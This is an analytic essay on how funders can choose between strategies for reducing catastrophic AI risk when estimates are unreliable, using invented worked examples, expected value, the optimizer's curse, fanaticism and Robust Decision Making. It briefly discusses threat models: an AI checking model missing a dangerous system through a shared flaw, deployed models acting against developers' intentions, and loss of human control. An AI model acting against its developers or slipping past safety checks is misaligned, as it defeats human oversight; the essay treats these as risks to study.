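# Choosing strategies for reducing AI risk when the estimates are unreliable

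## The choice between strategies and why its numbers are unreliable

People who want to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can take different approaches. Researchers can look for technical methods that keep very capable systems under human control, campaigners can press governments to stop companies from building such systems, and governments can prepare for a crisis. Money and working years spent on one of these efforts can't be spent on the others, so people have to choose between them. That choice depends on probabilities and effects that nobody knows how to estimate well.

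A charitable foundation might have a single budget and three proposals to fund. The first would fund a campaign for an international halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. The second would fund technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The third would place AI experts in governments and help ministries plan for emergencies. The foundation's staff can work out what each proposal would cost, down to the salaries, but they can't look up how much each would lower the chance of catastrophe.

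Each proposal describes a strategy, a course of action that a person, funder, company or government could take to lower the risk from advanced AI. A strategy's final goal is its ultimate purpose, which here is to avoid an AI catastrophe and secure a good future. "Catastrophe" commonly covers human extinction and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Nobody can observe progress towards the final goal directly, so people often work towards a proximal goal (many writers say "intermediate goal"), which is nearer, easier to check and should serve the final one. A signed treaty would be a proximal goal for the campaigners, and a reliable test for deception in AI models might be one for the researchers.

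A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, such as a credence of 40 per cent that states will cooperate on AI. The expected value of a strategy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives saved. The forum post *How to think about an uncertain future* distinguishes expected value as an ideal from expected value calculations as a tool. A funder could accept that the best action is the one with the highest true expected value and still doubt that multiplying guesses together will find it.

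### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A casino deals with risk in the ordinary sense. Its owners do not know where a roulette ball will land, but they know the odds on every number and can work out their average takings. A car insurer can estimate its risk nearly as well, because it has records of accidents among similar drivers. In the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by about 20 per cent depending on which records it uses, which is good enough for the business.

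In the 1920s, the economist Frank Knight distinguished calculable risk of this kind from incalculable uncertainty. Analysts now use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their values. The research organisation RAND helped to develop planning methods for such situations. The definition in its *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about the right model of how the main forces in a system affect one another.

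The foundation faces all of these problems at once. Its advisers disagree about the model, in particular about how much alignment research would change what AI companies do. They cannot say how likely rival states are to keep a treaty. They also differ on values, since one adviser would accept a decade's delay in AI-designed medicines for a small fall in the chance of extinction and another would not. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI regulation in general faces deep uncertainty because neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause.

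People facing deep uncertainty still know some things. For example, the computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers directed and checked it. But the foundation can't work out from such trends how its grant would change the chance of catastrophe. Four separate difficulties make that effect hard to estimate.

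### Why the estimates are unreliable

**There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk.** No AI system has driven humanity extinct or permanently taken control from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with asteroids. Thousands of small impacts are on record, and scientists can model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Even a long list of minor AI failures would not allow the same extrapolation without a similar rule relating minor failures to irreversible ones.

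An analyst can still base an estimate on a set of events that look similar, which statisticians call a reference class. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried this for human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Different ways of choosing and combining the classes gave starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference. Freitas Groff still reads the exercise as a non-speculative case for concern. That seems fair, because a foundation might reasonably act on any number in that range, though it would not spend the same amount at both ends.

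**Models of the danger omit possibilities.** Engineers at a nuclear power station use fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible results. These methods suit a plant whose parts the engineers know. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modelling for the most capable AI systems as still in its early stages. According to the paper, making the models comprehensive and capturing how the parts of a danger depend on each other is still an unsolved problem.

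An estimate can be badly wrong because it omits a connection between two failures. Suppose developers use an AI model to check the safety of new AI systems and, with made-up figures, that one new system in a hundred is dangerous and the checking model misses one dangerous system in a hundred. An analyst who treats the two failures as independent multiplies the rates and concludes that one system in 10,000 will be dangerous and pass the check. But developers may have built both models on the same foundation, and Kolt and colleagues point out that safety failures with a common origin of that kind may be connected. If the flaw that makes a system dangerous also makes the checking model miss it, the true figure could be close to one in a hundred, nearly a hundred times the analyst's estimate.

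A cautious analyst will want to allow for mistakes like this. But as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. The analyst has to use judgement to decide how much to allow. When the estimated shift in the chance of catastrophe is a few hundredths of a percentage point, that judgement can easily outweigh everything the model calculated.

**Experts disagree widely.** Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from effectively zero to 99 per cent, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes. Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different events, but much of it does not. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Pooling facts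 would not resolve disagreements of this kind, because the experts interpret the same facts differently.

One such dispute is about how fast AI will progress once AI systems can do most AI research. Some researchers expect years of progress within months, while others expect shortages of data and hardware, or diminishing returns, to hold the pace down for a decade or more. The foundation's decision depends on which is right, because better-prepared ministries are worth little if a crisis begins and ends inside one laboratory before any ministry hears of it. Averaging the experts' forecasts would produce a single number, but not an obviously more reliable one. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why an average should be more accurate when most of the forecasters might share the same biases.

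**The sign of an action's effect is unknown.** Even if the foundation somehow obtained a trustworthy forecast of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would still need to know how much its own money would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues note that such a forecast is little help in judging whether a given action would change the probability. The action might also raise the probability instead of lowering it. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance.

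Slowing AI development, for example, could reduce some risks and increase others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for restraint because safety researchers need time with each generation of AI systems. If developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers can use systems of any given capability for only half as long. But a slower schedule also keeps existing systems in use for longer, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the longer a deployed model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the pace of development and finds the same trade-off, so whether delay reduces the total risk depends on which of the opposing effects is larger.

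The choice between strategies can be finely balanced, as a short calculation shows. Economists describe such dangers with a hazard rate, which here is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes 18 months as the length of the dangerous period at full speed. If the hazard rate is 1 per cent a month throughout, the chance of getting through those 18 months without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 18, or about 83 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is invented, and holding it constant is a simplification, because the danger should rise as systems become more capable.

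Suppose a slowdown stretches the period to 36 months. If the extra safety research halves the monthly hazard, the chance of coming through is again about 83 per cent and the delay has achieved nothing. If research cuts the hazard to 0.3 per cent, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. If research cuts it only to 0.8 per cent, the chance falls to about 75 per cent and the slowdown has done harm. Whether a slowdown helps or does harm therefore depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured this. Specialists also dispute whether other popular aims in AI policy help or do harm.

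### A worked example with invented numbers

It helps to try the different ways of choosing on one small example. The numbers in it are invented, so nobody should cite them as estimates.

The foundation's three strategies are Halt (the campaign for an international halt), Research (technical alignment research) and Capacity (expert, prepared governments). Its staff sort the possible futures into those where alignment turns out to be easy, those where it is hard and the leading states cooperate, and those where it is hard and the states do not cooperate. They measure effects in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the probability of avoiding catastrophe. An entry of +6 means that the grant would raise that probability from, say, 80 per cent to 80.06 per cent, compared with not spending the money at all.

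| | 1. Alignment easy | 2. Alignment hard, states cooperate | 3. Alignment hard, states do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Halt | −4 | +20 | −2 |
| Research | +6 | +4 | +1 |
| Capacity | +3 | +6 | +2 |

The +20 for Halt applies to the case the campaigners have in mind, in which the problem is hard, governments are willing to act together, and a halt gives researchers more time. Both negative entries are also for Halt.

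Where alignment is easy, the loss is −4 because careful companies would probably have built safe systems on the ordinary schedule, and they are the most likely to obey a halt. Less scrupulous developers carry on in secret, or everyone rushes to catch up when the halt ends, and the careful companies have lost their lead by the time the dangerous period begins. Where alignment is hard and states do not cooperate, a campaign can still persuade some governments to stop. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through the decision to sign a halt treaty, lists the danger of falling behind nations that do not sign or do not comply. If the nations that fall behind are the more cautious ones, less cautious nations end up with the most capable systems. The loss is only −2 because the outlook was already poor, so stopping the careful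 developers gives up less safety.

The same paper notes that a nation that halts also forgoes economic, scientific and medical benefits. The table leaves these out because its unit is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, but someone who cares about a good future as well as a safe one would want to count them. The table also treats the credences as fixed, as if a campaign for a treaty had no influence on whether states cooperate. Each number in it stands for many different situations, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision in this way.

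Advocates of each strategy would fill in the table differently. A campaigner for a halt would assign less credence to the easy future, and might also lower the entries for Research, based on the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that safety research depends on restraint in building more capable systems. Alignment researchers could answer with an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that current models help safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years earlier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports his argument and treats it as a reason for optimism, but one that gives regulators no number they could rely on.

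Someone who works on government capacity might lower the +20, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists protracted negotiations and lost regulatory flexibility among the downsides of international coordination. The same report finds only limited evidence on how well current AI risk management practices work in the real world, so the entries for Capacity are no better supported than the rest. These people need not be careless or dishonest to disagree, because the evidence is consistent with all of their tables.

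### Rival ways of choosing

Writers have proposed several ways to choose a strategy despite unreliable estimates. One is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying a strategy's effect in each possible future by one's credence in that future, adding up the results and choosing the strategy with the largest total. A more cautious funder can set a standard for an acceptable result and choose the strategy that meets it in as many plausible futures as possible. Others prefer the strategy that needs the fewest outside things to go right. Some planners prepare only for futures in which their effort can change the outcome. Planners can also aim at proximal goals and judge the work by whether it reaches them. A person may instead conclude that nobody can justifiably compare the strategies' long-run effects, and suspend judgement about which is best.

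## Maximising expected value with best estimates

A foundation that maximises expected value takes the best credences it can get, however rough, and funds the strategy with the highest total. At the starting credences, Halt's total is 0.4 × (−4) + 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.6 basis points. Research totals 3.6 and Capacity 3.2, so the foundation funds Research. People can recommend this procedure without believing the inputs are accurate. They think that a funder who refuses to write the numbers down still has to choose, and will rely on the same guesses without examining them.

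### Why put numbers on guesses

Suppose the foundation's director distrusts the credences and funds the campaign for a halt on instinct. If she accepts the effects in the table and thinks futures 1 and 3 equally likely, Halt is the best choice only if her credence in the cooperative future is above about 29 per cent. She may well think it is that likely, but her colleagues can't challenge a belief she has never stated. If she writes the figure down, they can ask which governments she expects to sign.

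Numbers also help a funder treat its grants consistently. If one team pays $10 million for a project that it expects to yield 2 basis points, while another team rejects a project that would yield 3 basis points for $5 million, the funder could have bought more safety for less money. Staff can easily miss this when they judge each proposal by its general merits, but a common unit makes it visible.

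Decision theorists also argue from coherence. If the director prefers Halt to Research, Research to Capacity and Capacity to Halt, she would pay a small fee for each swap to an option she likes better, and after three swaps she would have the option she started with and less money. To avoid this she needs a consistent ranking. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger result about gambles with known odds. Anyone who can rank all such gambles consistently, and who meets two further conditions on how preferences respond to probabilities, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some measure of how good the outcomes are. The statistician Leonard Savage later extended the approach to cases without known odds, where a person's choices reveal credences as well.

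These theorems are about consistency, so a person with absurd credences can satisfy all their conditions. People who think that long-run effects cannot be compared also reject the condition that a rational person must rank every pair of options, and risk-averse decision theories drop the condition that mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles should not change which one a person prefers.

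The example measures benefits in basis points of probability, which gives the method some further support. If future 2 has a 20 per cent chance and Halt would add 20 basis points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that future, this adds 4 basis points to the overall chance. Someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no obvious reason to value those 4 basis points less than 4 certain ones. Caution about money is different, because a second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first did. Still, the argument assumes that the 20 per cent estimate deserves some trust.

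### Finding the numbers that matter

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the decision changes. Let *p* be the credence in future 2, and split the rest equally between the other two futures. Halt then scores 23*p* − 3 and Research scores 3.5 + 0.5*p*. The two scores are equal when *p* is 6.5/22.5, which gives the director's figure of 29 per cent.

| Credences in futures 1, 2 and 3 | Halt | Research | Capacity |
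|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Each strategy leads in one row, and none of the three sets of credences is unreasonable. Doubling the credence in cooperation almost quadruples Halt's score but hardly changes Research's. Capacity leads for someone who is pessimistic about both alignment and diplomacy. The staff can also test the estimated effects by varying them. At the starting credences, Halt overtakes Research only if its +20 rises above +30. Changing Research's effect in future 3 from +1 to +2 would not change the decision, so the staff should use their meeting to discuss whether states would cooperate.

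They could also pay to find out more. If the foundation learned which future it was in, it would fund Research in future 1, Halt in future 2 and Capacity in future 3. Before learning the answer, it could expect 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 2, or 7.2 basis points, which is twice the 3.6 it expects from funding Research now. The difference of 3.6 basis points is the value of perfect information, and no study could be worth more than that.

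A real study would be less reliable. Suppose a study of whether future 2 is the actual one would be right 80 per cent of the time, whichever the answer. A positive finding would raise the foundation's credence in future 2 from 20 to 50 per cent, and it would fund Halt, with an expected 8.5 basis points. After a negative finding it would stay with Research, at about 3.5. Positive findings would occur 32 per cent of the time, so the foundation could expect about 5.1 basis points overall. Even if the study used up a fifth of the budget and the effects shrank in proportion, it could still expect about 4.1. A study that could only move the credence to 15 or 25 per cent would have no value for this decision, because the foundation would choose Research at either figure.

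The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply similar reasoning to society as a whole in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argue that people who doubt every direct way of improving the far future could fund research into which ones would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. The research helps only if later funders act on it. Investing has a further drawback for AI risk, because money held for 30 years can't help prevent a danger that arrives in ten.

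### A published estimate, step by step

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates what share of national income would be worth spending to reduce that risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value that US government agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, which is about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. He assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, when a typical American who is 40 today will have about 30 years left to live instead of 40. Adjusting for those ten years and discounting the future by 1 per cent a year reduces the value to about 120 years of consumption.

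Jones then assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on prevention. One per cent of 120 is 1.2, so removing the whole risk would be worth 1.2 years of income. He supposes that even unlimited spending could remove only half of the risk, which would be worth 0.6 years.

The calculation also depends on how effective the spending is. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. His approximate formula then subtracts 1 divided by (0.5 × 10), or 0.2, from the 0.6, which gives 40 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. But the approximation holds only for small amounts, and solving the full equation gives 15.8 per cent. That spending would lower the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

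Jones varies the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the inputs | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5% |

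Of the three levels of effectiveness, the best spending is highest at the baseline of 50 per cent. At 20 per cent, the money achieves too little to justify spending as much, and at 80 per cent, a smaller amount achieves most of the risk reduction. The baseline gives no weight to future people, so the large figures don't depend on a vast future population. In some cases the best spending is zero, for example if the starting risk is only 0.1 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing inputs at random from ranges he chose. The best spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations.

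The average across Jones's simulations may not be the best amount for a real government to spend. In each simulation, Jones finds the best spending for someone who knows the inputs, but a government has to choose one amount before it knows them. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't name the exact figure but that it is far above current spending. This more modest conclusion seems better supported.

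The starting risk is also open to challenge. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. If those incentives favoured leaving people alone, the starting risk could be so low that it would be best to spend nothing.

For the foundation, though, the weakest input is the effect of its spending. Jones has no record of what safety spending achieves, so he assumes a value and tests others. He also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, which excludes the negative entries in the foundation's table. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) avoid the question by assuming that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no available spending does. On that assumption, they find that society should be willing to give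 up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year, even on very low estimates of the risk. Both calculations support spending more on safety in general, but they don't help the foundation choose between a treaty campaign and a laboratory.

Estimates of the value of one person's career are even less reliable. The forum post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimated that a new researcher's work was worth about as much as donating $5 million a year to effective global health charities. Its author, a first-year university student, put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.75 per cent, which he believed was a forecasting group's estimate. A member of the group then pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. The post's result is roughly proportional to this input, which was too low by a factor of more than 30.

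The mistake shows how fragile such estimates are, but it also supports using explicit numbers, since listing the inputs meant a reader could find the error. Another reader complained that the model left out the chance that safety research does harm. The author suggested a 90 per cent chance that doubling the number of researchers cuts the risk by 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by as much. On those figures, the expected cut falls from 10 to 8 per cent. The post has no evidence for the 10 per cent chance of harm.

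A different calculation, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, puts the work needed to save one life at five minutes with its median inputs and a year with its cautious ones. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the second figure is 24,000 times the first.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors of this size blur the results and also bias the choice. Suppose that all three of the foundation's strategies are really worth 3 basis points, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but seven times out of eight at least one of them is 5, and the foundation will pick a strategy with that estimate. The chosen strategy's estimate averages 4.5, although the strategy is worth only 3. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis, named this effect the optimizer's curse.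 It gets worse as a funder compares more options. It also favours options with the least reliable estimates, since a wild guess is more likely than a careful measurement to be far too high.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping expected value but changing the estimates that go into it. The funder starts with a prior, her view of how good such projects usually are, formed before she looks at this one. She then moves from the prior towards the new estimate, and moves less if the estimate is unreliable. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed (bell-shaped), the adjusted estimate equals the prior mean plus a fraction of the gap between the new estimate and that mean. The fraction is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

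If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is divided by 1 plus the square of its error. A speculative project with an estimated value of 10 and an error of 5 is divided by 26, which shrinks it to about 0.38. A well-studied project with an estimated value of 2 and an error of 0.5 is divided by 1.25, which shrinks it only to 1.6. The well-studied project's adjusted value is about four times that of the speculative one, even though its original estimate was a fifth as large.

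The same adjustment could change the foundation's choice. With a 40 per cent credence in future 2, Halt scored highest at 6.2, against 3.9 for Capacity and 3.7 for Research. Suppose the staff think such grants usually yield about 2 basis points, with a standard deviation of 2. They give Halt's score an error of 4, because it rests on a kind of treaty that nobody has negotiated, and give the other two scores an error of 1. The adjusted scores are 2.8 for Halt, 3.4 for Research and 3.5 for Capacity, so Capacity now ranks first.

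A campaigner for a halt could fairly ask where those errors came from. GiveWell could base its prior on many health projects with measured results, but no one has a comparable record for attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe. Even for the risk itself, Freitas Groff's starting points were very far apart. The bell-shaped prior is also open to dispute, because it treats a project ten times better than usual as almost impossible. If a few projects are far better than the rest, a very high estimate deserves more weight than Karnofsky's formula gives it.

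But taking the estimate at face value also assumes that, before the estimate was made, the grant was as likely to have an enormous effect as a modest one. Hardly any funder believes that. So some shrinking seems right, and a funder who can't defend one particular amount can at least try several and see whether the ranking changes. In the foundation's case, the ranking depends on how much less the staff trust Halt's estimate than the other two.

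### Can the case for AI safety work survive large errors?

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They choose inputs they regard as very cautious and show how far the resulting estimate still exceeds what their argument needs.

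In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, although the expert estimates they cite run from 1 to 10 per cent. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That spending would therefore reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and each $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. If humanity's future contains 10²⁴ people, each $100 saves a trillion lives in expectation. On their most restricted estimate, in which people stay on Earth for about a million years, the future contains 10¹⁴ people and each $100 saves 100 lives. Insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for doing good in the near term, save about 0.025 lives per $100.

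Even the lowest figure is 4,000 times the figure for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a sceptic could reverse the result by accepting the smallest estimate of the future's size, putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.001 per cent and assuming that $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. AI safety work would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider that combination unreasonable, though they acknowledge that the point is contentious. They respond to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary by arguing that a set of credences can be unreasonable even when nobody has a conclusive argument against it.

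Defenders of maximising expected value argue that a decision-maker can allow for considerations nobody has thought of yet by adding a catch-all possibility, and still act reasonably on her present assessment. Writers who favour imprecise credences, or who think the catch-all is too unclear to assess, reject this. Their objection is part of the argument for suspending judgement.

A 4,000-fold margin can absorb a large overestimate of the benefit, but not a mistake about whether the spending helps or harms. Suppose the spending has a 55 per cent chance of helping and a 45 per cent chance of doing equal harm. The expected benefit falls to a tenth, or 10 lives per $100, which is still 400 times better than bednets. If the chances are reversed, the expected result is a loss of 10 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to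 backfire as to succeed. Their view is plausible for research on detecting deception in AI models, but less obviously right for a campaign that might slow down only the careful companies.

The margin also compares AI risk reduction with bednets, whereas the foundation has to choose between three ways of reducing AI risk. Its scores for Research and Capacity differ by 0.4 basis points. Inputs that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand are good enough to rank AI risk reduction above bednets, but they are useless for settling a gap that small.

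### Tiny chances of enormous value

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a private donor who gives $10,000 to reduce AI risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion, if the benefits scale down in proportion. The same money spent on bednets would save two or three people. The AI donation has a much higher expected value, but it will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

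In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that any certain good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a much greater one. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, which many people take as a sign that the theory is wrong. For example, if someone claimed to have a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the future a trillion trillion times better, a consistent maximiser would have to send them money unless she could show that the true chance was far smaller.

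Rejecting fanaticism is hard too, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show. In their argument, a person who is certain to receive a benefit is offered a swap that makes the benefit ten times larger but lowers the chance of getting it by 1 per cent of its current level. Most people would accept. If the same swap is offered repeatedly, after 2,000 swaps the chance has fallen to about one in 540 million, and the prize is too large to imagine. Someone who accepts every swap ends up a fanatic, while someone who stops has to say that at that point no prize, however great, could make up for a slightly lower chance. The only alternative is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has to accept one of these three conclusions.

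The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues for accepting fanaticism as the least bad option. One of his reasons is that rejecting it can make someone's choice depend on events she can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

Non-fanatics usually either cap the total value that a future can have or ignore chances below some threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) raises the problem of distant events against the cap. Under a cap, the worth of an action today depends on how much good the universe already contains, including in past societies and alien civilisations. If it already contains a great deal, one person's actions change the total so little that value is almost linear over the range they affect, and the capped view recommends much the same as the uncapped one.

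If everyone ignores chances below some threshold, a group can miss a reduction in risk that its members could achieve together. Suppose 100,000 people could each give $10,000 to AI safety, and the total of $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. Each gift would reduce the risk by an average of one in 10 billion, so if they all ignore chances below one in a billion, none of them gives.

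This dispute matters less to a large funder than to a private donor. In the example, Research raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 3.6 basis points, or about one in 2,800, and governments routinely pay to reduce risks of that size. Jones counts only people who are already alive, so his calculation doesn't depend on an enormous future. If the case for a grant works only when 10²⁴ future people are included, the funder has run into fanaticism and has good reason to redo the calculation without them.

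### Futures that are safe but not good

The foundation's table gives every future without a catastrophe the same value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended a similar rule of thumb, called Maxipok, under which people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue that the rule leaves out too much.

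In one thought experiment, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make authoritarian control permanent and the future 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though expected value is higher without it. If the future is worth 1 when humanity survives without the government, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

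MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect into two parts to show where the loss comes from. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, with the subscript *x* for the action and *b* for doing nothing. The change in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part is called existential impact and the second trajectory impact. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05, for a total of −0.04. The foundation's basis points measure only existential impact.

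Leaving out the second part would do little harm if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it. The first is that any decent civilisation may eventually work out what is good and pursue it, but an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that value may have a low upper limit that most surviving societies would nearly reach. There is no matching limit on how bad a future can be, however, so terrible futures could still differ enormously from one another. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so that only a society devoted to it would achieve much value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this last claim, but they note that groups with different values might divide the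 resources between them, and the result could then lie anywhere between worthless and ideal.

Bostrom's defenders could also say that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. In the summary of its paper *Against Maxipok*, Forethought answers that advanced AI could enforce a constitution or a dictator's wishes indefinitely, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies for changes. Forethought thinks some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

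The foundation's ranking is sensitive to small changes in how good the surviving future is. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 80 per cent. Research leads Capacity by 0.4 basis points, which is 0.00004 of the value of a surviving future. Capacity would catch up if well-prepared governments also made that future better by one part in 20,000, which they might do by writing fairer rules for sharing the wealth that AI creates. But these governments might also find it easier to control their citizens, and then Capacity would fall further behind.

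MacAskill and Assadi are right that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is an incomplete measure of what the foundation wants. Completing it means also estimating how each strategy would affect the quality of the world if catastrophe were avoided, and the staff have even less evidence for that than for the chance of avoiding catastrophe. One reader of Forethought's summary objected that this second effect is beside the point while nobody knows whether stopping AI or continuing alignment research would reduce the risk. The reader is right about the practical difficulty, but the objection goes too far, because a funder who can't choose between two strategies on safety grounds has more reason to ask which would leave a better world if it worked.

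## Choosing a strategy that does acceptably in many futures

When the staff had a 40 per cent credence in the cooperative future, Halt had the highest expected value of the three strategies, at 6.2 basis points, but it would still do harm in two of the three futures. If the staff were wrong about how likely states are to cooperate, Halt could leave the world less safe than if they had spent nothing. Some planners try to avoid this by looking for the futures in which each strategy fails. They prefer a strategy that does acceptably in a wide range of futures to one that does best on a single set of estimates.

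Engineers and operations researchers developed this approach, which they call decision making under deep uncertainty. Its best-known method is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed around 2000. They accept maximising expected value when people know the odds. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that when people plan from a forecast without knowing the odds, they may never agree on a plan because they disagree about the forecast, or they may agree on one that fails when the future turns out differently.

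### Robust Decision Making step by step

Robust Decision Making builds on two older methods. In scenario planning, an organisation writes detailed stories about two or three possible futures and plans for each. In assumption-based planning, it looks for the assumptions that would make its plan fail if they turned out to be false. Robust Decision Making adds a computer, which can test every option in thousands of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate the method with a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

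Robalino and Lempert listed three options: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together. They built a model in which many simulated energy users choose technologies, and these choices affect the economy and later choices. They generated futures by varying the model's inputs. Scientists know some inputs well, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation. For others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth, the evidence supports only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest.

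To find where each option does badly, Robalino and Lempert next identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied them, and measured how far each option fell short of the best one in each future. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had differing preferences and either the technology improved as more people used it or people learned about it by adopting it. Analysts who find a weakness can amend the option, add the new version to the list and run everything again. Before recommending an option, they search the wider range of combinations of inputs for futures in which it fails.

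This method uses probabilities only late in the analysis, if at all. Robalino and Lempert worked out how likely severe climate damage and those features of the economy would have to be for the combined policy to do better than the alternatives. The foundation's director similarly found that Halt is the best choice only when credence in the cooperative future is above 29 per cent. Lempert and his colleagues say that their method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs but doesn't determine the best strategy, so people still have to decide.

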